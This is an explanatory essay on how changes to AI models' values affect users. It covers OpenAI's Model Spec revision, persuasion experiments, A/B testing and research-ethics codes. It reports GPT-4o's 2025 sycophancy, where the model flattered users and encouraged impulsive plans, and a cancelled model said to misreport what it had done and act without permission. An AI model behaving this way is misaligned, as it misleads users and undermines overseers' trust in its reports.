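OpenAI made many changes to its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It added guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what a person wants, and new defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms. It removed most of its detailed style guidance but kept a strong default that the model should approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they would like it.

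*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and judges them "philosophically and practically similar", although the number of simultaneous edits makes the update resemble holistic change. The absolute prohibitions are the same, and the order in which the model should obey OpenAI, developers and users is essentially unchanged. Mowshowitz does regret that OpenAI cut back passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and that the company classed this as removing style guidance.

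The question about the 81-year-old mother suggests why the practical difference might be modest. Faithfulness to intent favors helping the daughter get her mother to agree to the move. Human agency could mean the daughter's or the mother's, and care extends to everyone the advice affects. The five names don't settle whose wishes count for more. Similarly, Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added worked examples have answers too obvious to help much with hard cases.

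The new document did not immediately produce a new model. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is still testing ways to train the values into them. The models' behavior may therefore change gradually, over several models.

So the reorganization belongs firmly in the right-hand column of the table and less firmly in the bottom row. The Spec's text changed a great deal, but the behavior it describes seems to have changed less. In attitude, the reorganization is closer to Popper's piecemeal reform than to the holism he criticized, since OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree and says it will keep revising the document. But Popper's point about hidden causes still applies fully. If people find next year's models colder, the reason could be the removed passage about loving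 humanity, the emphasis on intent, the dropped style rules or a training method unrelated to the Spec.

### Should piecemeal change be the norm for a worldwide model?

Several of Popper's reasons for piecemeal change are stronger for a worldwide model than for a nation. Developers know little about how training a model on some examples will alter its other answers, and even less about how those answers will affect a billion different lives. They also have no tested body of advice to follow. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) notes how little independent guidance exists for writing model specs. A company that changes one thing at a time at least has a chance of tracing a problem to its source.

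Popper's point about agreement also applies to AI models. Users around the world disagree about what children owe their parents, but hardly anyone wants a model to help a swindler empty a mother's bank account. A company that only tries to remove plain harms therefore needs a much narrower mandate than one that sets out to improve humanity's morals. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* shows a similar reluctance. It explains that OpenAI doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because this would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

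A company that leaves its model's current values in place is still taking a position, and that position affects everyone who uses the model. If the model's current answers nudge families to overrule elderly parents, they will keep doing so, reaching as many people as new answers would, with no more consent.

The harm caused by delay can be estimated. Suppose a model gives seriously bad advice to 100,000 people a month, and the company that makes it knows twelve equally useful corrections. If the company makes all twelve at once and they work, the bad advice stops. If it makes one at the start of each month, 550,000 more people get bad advice over the year. The slower method is justified only if it prevents comparable harm, such as harm from a faulty correction that the company would otherwise have missed.

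Defenders of caution can reply that existing values have at least held up in use, whereas new ones are untested. This is a good argument for keeping old institutions such as marriage law, which has had centuries of complaints and amendments. But a model's current values may be a year old, and perhaps nobody ever compared them with an alternative. A rule of small steps would protect whichever value the company's first model happened to prioritize, whether safety or independence, and that accident of timing is a weak reason to favor one over the other. Waiting to learn more isn't neutral either, because, as the technology scholar David Collingridge observed, a technology tends to become harder to change by the time its effects are clear.

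Values may also be intertwined in Alexander's sense. If a company makes its model more honest in one update and leaves kindness for the next, the model could spend months giving frightened people blunt news about their test results. This is a reason to change some values together, and it fits OpenAI's case for organizing its guidance around a few underlying values. Whether models trained this way judge better in unfamiliar cases is an empirical question, and OpenAI has promised results later.

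Small edits can also add up to a large change that nobody had the chance to debate. The October reorganization made the news, and critics could go through it line by line. Fifty edits to a model's private instructions might move its values further and attract no comment. Popper expected large plans to be the ones that escape criticism, but the reorganization was easier to criticize than a series of small private edits would be.

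On balance, changing one value at a time is a sensible default where the present values do no grave harm and can be separated from one another, mainly because it lets people find out what went wrong. It is a poor rule where a known harm is continuing. In either case, how many people to expose is a separate decision, which a company can control through a staged release to a few users before the rest. OpenAI could train all five values into a model and give it to one user in a hundred, or it could change a single sentence for everybody. The second change is more piecemeal but may well be more dangerous.

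## How far one model's values move the people who use it

A sentence added to the instructions of a model with a billion users is dangerous only if some of those users think or act differently because of it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the shift ranged from 21 percentage points after one conversation to about one point after eight weeks. Much of the difference depends on what the researchers told the model to do and how soon afterwards they measured the result.

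### Open persuasion

The largest effects come from experiments in which a model openly argues for a position. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In three of the four experiments, people discussed a British policy and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

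The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person, and an AI model raised 21 pence more.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, so people apparently did little to filter out the errors.

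When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first.

Views about well-known politicians seem harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris. It may also be easier to weaken a view than to strengthen it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that conversations with AI made participants less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but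 found no evidence that a model could make them more confident.

### Covert argument in ordinary use

When a company changes its model's values, people usually encounter the change through ordinary use rather than in a paid debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to this. They built a chatbot app and gave registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each person in one of those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly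 argued against their position.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and the open effect was 0.36. Facebook's 2014 experiment on its users' moods found effects of at most 0.02. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was growing.

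One reason was that the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app. Even then, four in ten never encountered it. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings met more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, and their views moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak form of argument.

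Timing also favored the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last encountered an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure but less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

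These results probably understate what a value change can do when users raise the subject themselves. If a company changes how its model weighs independence against safety, the change can affect the model's answer when the daughter asks about her mother. In a side experiment closer to this case, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

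### Default answers and moral advice

A model can also influence people without being told to persuade them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests of 1968 over the teaching of minority history. Some people read Wikipedia's summaries and others read accurate ones by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries gave slightly more liberal answers than Wikipedia readers to related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate. The difference was 0.1 on a five-point scale, about half the difference when the researchers asked the model for a liberal slant.

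This result is fragile, because when Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. Two smaller experiments found that a model's slant affected decisions. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 people whether to change US defense spending, and those who used a chatbot that framed the issue around particular values chose differently from those who used a neutral one. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* reports that people moved toward the partisan bias of the model they consulted. The study had 299 participants, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*.

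Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in Britain everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Each person read four sentences of AI-written advice, which favored either keeping the promise or taking the money. People who got selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than people who got altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than a human philosopher made no detectable difference.

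In their second study, 490 people first tried out the AI adviser, which the researchers had set up to give useless advice to half of them. Asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three potted plants. People who had seen such advice were about as responsive to the adviser's later advice on a dilemma as people who had seen good advice. A third study found that recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations with none, though absurd reasons seemed to weaken them. The second study may overstate how easily people are swayed, because it used only two dilemmas, chosen because advice had clearly shifted people's judgments on them in the first study. The basic finding extends beyond Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries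 tended to adjust their moral judgments toward AI advice, even though they trusted human advisers more.

A model that flatters users also takes a kind of moral stance, because it sides with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a model that either flattered them or didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than the others did. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined quarrels and 1,605 participants. In an earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

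Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended, not whether they later apologized. They also compared flattery with less agreeable advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may come from the less agreeable model making people doubt themselves. That would fit the finding that AI weakens political views more easily than it strengthens them. Either way, which of the two models people used affected how they saw their quarrels, and they trusted the flattering one more.

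### From a small average to a large population

If a change in a model's values moved opinion among 100 million users by one percentage point, a million people would hold a different view, which could decide a close election. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* makes a similar argument about small biases repeated in billions of daily conversations. A company might not need to tailor its arguments, since Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that customized messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

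The multiplication is correct, but it multiplies the uncertainty too. For 100 million people, the confidence interval in the covert experiment runs from 1.6 million moving the wrong way to 3.7 million moving the intended way. Velez and colleagues also altered the app to bring up economics and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users would probably encounter fewer covert arguments.

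Effects can also fade before they add up. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release about the history experiment, suggests that modest effects could compound with frequent use. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, though, only about a seventh of the models' effect remained after a typical gap of ten months. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it shrank by about 18 percent a month. At that rate, a model that moved opinion by one point every month would eventually shift it by just under six points and hold it there, instead of adding twelve points every year. Six points is still a lot, but the calculation assumes that each month's use has as much effect as the first, and the covert experiment found no growth over eight weeks. Most of the shift would fade after a rollback, though some people might already have acted on their changed opinions.

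Effects can also cancel out. The covert chatbot argued against each user's position, so it pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other. Its one-point effect is the average shift in the intended direction, so the total number of supporters could stay almost the same. The effects of rival models that lean in opposite directions could also cancel out.

This kind of canceling can leave an election result unchanged and still leave individuals worse off. Suppose a model, after its values change, persuades one mother to move into a care home she will hate and another to stay out of one she needs. The average effect on moves is zero, but the change has harmed both women. A study that finds no average effect therefore doesn't rule out serious effects on particular people.

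Small effects may also grow as people pass them on. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* presents a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI system alters people's messages before others read them. In simulations on real network data, small biases spread and shifted opinion across the network. These results depend on assumptions about how people respond to one another, but experiments on individual users, like most of those above, would not detect this kind of spread.

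### Whether AI makes people more alike

A widely used model could reduce the variety of opinion even if the average opinion stayed the same. The clearest evidence comes from writing. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Those who could get ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more similar to one another.

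*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. People who write with AI suggestions on the screen spend less effort searching their memory for ideas and more on judging and developing the suggested ones. If many writers see similar suggestions, their texts will tend to become more alike. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI assistance affects readers' perceptions of a writer's opinions. Public debate could therefore appear to shift even where writers' own views had not.

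None of this shows that people's moral opinions are converging. Someone can write a more conventional story, or accept a smoother sentence, without changing their mind about what children owe their parents.

### The mathematics of shared error

Sharing an adviser has a cost even if the adviser is as good as any other. Suppose 1,000 families each ask how much weight, from 0 to 100, to give a parent's wish to stay at home, and suppose each family's question has a best answer. Every adviser's error has an average of zero and a variance of *s*², which is the average squared error. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*. For *n* advisers, the variance of their average error is

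$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

The first term in the numerator adds up the advisers' variances, and the second adds up the covariances between pairs of advisers.

If *s* is 10 points, *s*² is 100. For 1,000 independent advisers, *r* is 0 and the variance is 100/1,000 = 0.1, so the average is typically off by about 0.3 points, the square root of 0.1. This error is small because families who give the parent's wish too much weight offset families who give it too little. For 1,000 copies of one model, *r* is 1 and the variance stays at 100, so the average is typically off by 10 points, the same as with one adviser.

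| Correlation between advisers' errors | Typical error of the average of 1,000 advisers | Number of independent advisers who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 points | 91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 points | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 points | 2 |
| 1 | 10 points | 1 |

Human advisers aren't independent either. Doctors attend the same medical schools, and neighbors often share a religion. The table shows that even a correlation of 0.1 makes 1,000 advisers worth only about ten independent ones, so the fair comparison is between copies of a model and people who already share many errors.

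A family that consults one copy of a model is no worse off than a family that consults one equally skilled human, but the mistakes are distributed differently. If 1,000 families each consult one adviser, and each adviser has a 10 percent chance of giving seriously bad advice, an average of 100 families will get bad advice whether the advisers are independent or identical. With independent advisers, the number will almost always be between 70 and 130, whereas with identical copies there is a 90 percent chance that no family gets bad advice and a 10 percent chance that all of them do.

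The second pattern is harder to learn from. Families with different advisers can compare what happened to them, much as people could compare free and slave states, but families who all got the same bad advice have no such contrast. One advantage of copies is that once someone finds the error, a single correction can fix it for everyone.

### Rival models and users' own judgment

Competition should reduce the correlation. If the 1,000 families divided evenly among four rival models with independent errors, the typical error of the average would fall from 10 points to 5. The reduction would be smaller if the models shared errors, and models can share errors even when they differ in how strongly they persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in experiments with 19,145 people and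 found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Rival companies train their models on much of the same text, which makes shared errors likely. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. This figure isn't the *r* in the formula, and the questions weren't about morality. But if the correlation between the four rival models were 0.6, the typical error would be 8.4 points, and competition would have reduced it by less than a fifth.

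Users' own judgment may help more. Suppose each family moves only a fifth of the way from its own view to the model's, and the families' own errors are independent. Even if they all use one model, the typical error of the average is about 2 points instead of 10. That is still about six times the error of 1,000 independent advisers.

How far a model moves people's views depends partly on what they think of it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. People who were first warned that the model was biased against their political party argued back more, and their beliefs changed 28 percent less. Most of the effect therefore remained despite the warning, and users who don't know that a model's values have changed won't have been warned.

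Models that adapt to their users complicate both replies. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, describes models that adjust to each user's ideology. Because these models answer different people differently, the advice one family gets is less correlated with the advice another gets. But the advice is also more likely to repeat the user's own mistakes. If the daughter underestimates how much her mother's independence matters, a model that adapts to her will tend to underestimate it too, and she will see little reason to object because she shares the mistake.

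## What an A/B test of model behavior can and cannot show

A company can run an A/B test to learn something about a value change before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI ran one in April 2025 on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in the test liked the update, and OpenAI released it to everyone. Within four days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it flattered people.

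### How the test works

Suppose a company is deciding whether its model should ask what the 81-year-old mother wants before advising her daughter. The company first picks a metric, the outcome it will compare, such as the share of users who return within a week. A program then randomly assigns each user to the current model or the changed one and keeps them on that version until the test ends. The company compares the two groups' averages and launches the changed model if it does better by more than chance would usually produce.

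Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in age, income, family troubles and anything else that nobody recorded. They also live through the same weeks, so a mild winter or an election affects both. The company has to choose the metric before the test, because choosing among many afterwards raises the chance of a false positive.

### How many people it takes

Statisticians often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. With *n* people in each group, chance alone makes the measured difference vary with a standard error of √(2/*n*). By the usual convention, a result counts as an effect if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a test to pass that threshold four times in five, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8√(2/*n*)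 and solving for *n* gives a rule of thumb:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.02 takes 40,000. The eight weeks of covert argument about basic income had a measured effect of 0.034. By this rule, an effect that small takes about 13,800 people per group to detect reliably, but the whole experiment had only 3,160. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can reduce the number needed, but seldom by that much.

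Rare harms take more people still. A trial that is just large enough to include one case can't show that the change caused it. To show that, the company has to compare rates. If the rate is *p*₁ with the old model and *p*₂ with the new one, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

To reliably detect a rise in harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 people, a company would need about 235,000 people per group, and it would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. With 40,000 per group, it would expect 4 cases and 8, and would detect the doubling only about one time in five. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in April 2025. Among that many people, the doubling would harm another 50,000.

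### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fullest public account of such a test going wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

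Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as math and coding, along with safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Expert staff also tried the model by hand. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage. The results were good. Drawing on interviews with employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that several candidates reached this stage. The winner, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

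Some of the expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

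OpenAI trusted its measurements over its testers' unease. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds this understandable, because AI researchers learn to trust what they can measure and perhaps hundreds of measurements looked fine.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model praised them absurdly. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. It also encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans, which OpenAI considered a safety problem. On Sunday night the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a rollback that took about a day.

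According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, whose gains in math, science and coding it wanted to keep. This did not restore a neutral model, because the March version was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give its testers' judgment more weight, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had given few details about this update, but said it would explain future ones, even subtle ones.

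### Why a favorable test missed the problem

The test measured users' approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating, so a good score was almost guaranteed. Testing more users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

OpenAI had relied on user approval for some time. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, describes how the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff warned that relying on the choices too much could make the model unsafe.

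People can approve more of a model that benefits them less. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the flattering model more, though it left them less willing to make amends. A company that ran an A/B test on trust or repeat use would have picked that model. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that on one exploratory measure, the share of people who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 percent. The same research covered about 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers most commenters had judged to be in the wrong, and AI models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them.

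One cause of sycophancy may be that the person who asks the question also grades the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks this is probably how it arises. When the daughter asks for advice about her mother, only the daughter can rate it.

The metric still has some merit, because users know their own purposes and a company that overrules them needs a reason. Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn model was a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. The complaints came from the most vocal users, so they are poor evidence about the average user. But a model's values matter most when it gives personal advice, and a gain on coding questions can hide a loss there if the company averages all the results together. Splitting the results by topic would have helped, though the company would still have needed to measure benefit,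 which is harder than measuring approval.

A separate problem was that OpenAI, according to its first statement, had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Fortune reported the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that the episode resembled New Coke, the recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it won blind taste tests with nearly 200,000 people. The company brought the old recipe back within three months. People may likewise prefer a slightly flattering answer when they compare two, but tire of flattery in every conversation. An A/B test can detect this if it keeps people on one version for long enough.

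A longer test also needs the right metric, because some people who are being harmed use the product more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a monthlong OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may result from loneliness as well as cause it. Still, if the metric is daily return, someone who comes back every day because they are growing dependent on a chatbot counts as a success.

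Some harms were probably too rare for a small test to detect. After it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. Detecting a rise to 0.08 percent, another 80,000 people, would take about 1.2 million users per group. OpenAI could run a test that large, since the two groups would make up 0.3 percent of its 800 million users. But in spring 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so a test of any size would not have measured this harm.

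### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has since worked on sycophancy, the fault it missed. In targeted tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less than 6 percent of the time, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-4o, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. In early measurements of live use, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

It is less clear that the company has changed its metrics. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back because the product is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with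 the goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

A newer method exposes no users to the candidate model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how staff take recent conversations, delete the old model's last reply, have the new model write another and count the bad replies. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports one kind of misbehavior that was 21 times as common as predicted. The method also can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a product that handles a billion messages a day, that could still mean nearly 5,000 cases daily.

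This kind of simulation would suit questions like how often a new model flatters people. It can't replace an A/B test for measuring effects on users, because it generates a single reply that nobody reads. It doesn't show what the daughter would write next or what she would do about her mother.

OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches at least once. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Users would resent these faults, so a harder test of the promise would be a model that users loved but testers distrusted, like the one in April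 2025.

### When one person's version affects another person

Even a long test with a good metric and millions of users rests on the assumption that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people get. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, recalls a farming example in which rain washes fertilizer from one plot onto the next. The untreated plot then grows better too, so the difference between the plots understates the fertilizer's effect. This kind of spillover is called interference.

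Suppose an A/B test gives a sister a flattering version of a model and her brother the current one. If she becomes less willing to apologize to him, the change has hurt both of them, but the company counts his unhappiness in the control group, so the difference between the groups understates the harm.

A simple equation shows what the test misses. Let *z* be 1 for a person with the new version and 0 for anyone else, and let *p* be the share of all users who have it. Suppose each person's outcome is

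$$Y = a + bz + cp$$

Here *a* is the average outcome when nobody has the new version, *p* is the share of people who have it, *b* is the effect of having it oneself, and *c* is the effect of everyone else having it. The treated group averages *a* + *b* + *cp* and the comparison group averages *a* + *cp*, so the difference between them is *b*. A universal release takes *p* from 0 to 1, so its effect is *b* + *c*. If *b* is 1 and *c* is −3, the test shows a gain of 1, but the launch causes a loss of 2. Adding more users to the test doesn't help, because *cp* is the same in both groups and cancels out at any sample size.

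Interference can also arise inside the company's own systems. Jeunen simulated recommendation methods that chose which of eleven items to show people. Some methods tried many items, while others mostly repeated whatever had worked. When all of them learned from shared data, the repetitive methods did very well because they benefited from the others' experiments. When each learned only from its own data, one of the experimenting methods performed clearly best. Assistants could have the same problem. At GPT-5's launch, the program that chose which model would answer a question kept learning from signals such as which responses users preferred. If a company pools such feedback during a test, each group's answers partly reflect the other group's preferences.

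Jeunen's simulation is deliberately simple, and he notes that researchers had not yet established how much this kind of interference distorts real tests. When a user asks about a spreadsheet, it hardly matters which version of the model their neighbors have. It matters more for a value that governs how people treat one another, because its effects on other people are much of the reason to care about it.

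The usual remedy is to randomize groups of people who affect one another. For the question about the mother, the company could assign whole households, if it knew which users lived together. For wider effects it could assign whole towns, but it would learn less from each user, because people in the same town resemble one another. With 10,000 users in each of 100 towns and a correlation of 0.01 between users in the same town, the million users provide about as much information as 9,900 independent users. The smallest effect the test can detect is about ten times as large as it would be with a million independent users.

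### Values that depend on everyone sharing them

Some values hurt the first people to adopt them but help, or at least do no harm, once everyone has adopted them. Suppose one model writes all job references and makes every candidate sound 20 points better than they are. Employers know this, so they subtract the average exaggeration from each letter. The company that makes the model now considers giving it a new value, honesty about candidates.

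Suppose a model exaggerates by 20 points in every letter, and an A/B test gives one percent of users an honest version. The average exaggeration is then 19.8 points. Employers subtract this average from every letter, so candidates with honest letters seem 19.8 points worse than they are and the rest seem 0.2 points better. The test therefore measures a 20-point penalty for honesty. If half of all users get the honest version, candidates with honest letters seem 10 points worse and the others 10 points better, so the measured penalty is the same. If all users get it, employers have nothing to subtract and see every candidate accurately. The actual penalty for the average candidate is zero, and employers no longer have to guess how much to subtract.

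A company that launches whatever wins its A/B tests will therefore tend to reject values like honesty in references and favor ones that help each user at other people's expense, such as coaching everyone to hold out for a better price. Each test would accurately measure what happens to one user when most others keep the old version, but the company would be using it to decide what to launch to everyone.

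A company can estimate how a model's new value affects people who don't receive it by giving the value to different shares of users in different places and measuring how everyone's outcomes change with the share. In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young graduates offered job counseling across 235 local areas in France. They found that some of the gains came at the expense of job seekers who weren't offered counseling. An ordinary comparison within one area would have overstated the program's benefit, because those losses widened the gap between the two groups.

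This works only if the places are separate. If employers read references from all over the world, they will discount letters from a town where letters are honest as much as any others, and honesty will again seem to hurt applicants. A value whose effect depends on the whole world sharing it can't be A/B tested, because there is no second world to compare. The company can still test parts of the reasoning, such as whether employers notice when letters become more honest. After that, it has to launch without a comparison group and compare the results with those from before the launch.

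## The Facebook emotional contagion study and the rules for research on people

Most people in an A/B test don't know they are in one. At a university or a drug company, researchers normally need people's consent and a committee's approval before they start. Facebook had neither when it ran an experiment on 689,003 of its users in 2012. After the study was published in 2014, people argued mainly about whether Facebook had needed them.

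### What the codes require

American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in 1947, at the trial of Nazi doctors. Under its first point, voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". People must be free to refuse, and they must know the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods before they agree.

Later codes kept this requirement and added detail. The World Medical Association adopted its Declaration of Helsinki for medical research in 1964. A US national commission wrote *The Belmont Report* (1979), which divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission thought that volunteers may want to know more about risks than patients do, because volunteers don't need the experiment the way patients need treatment. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, gives such principles legal force in the United States. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations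 (2019), investigators must tell people that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last and what risks are foreseeable.

The right to leave an experiment has grown stronger over time. The Nuremberg judges let subjects end an experiment once continuing seemed impossible to them. Under the Helsinki declaration and the Common Rule, people can leave at any time without penalty.

All four documents require researchers to weigh risks against benefits. The Nuremberg judges held that the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The Belmont commission allowed researchers to count benefits to society but gave special weight to effects on the people in the study. It also told researchers to impose only the risks the study requires.

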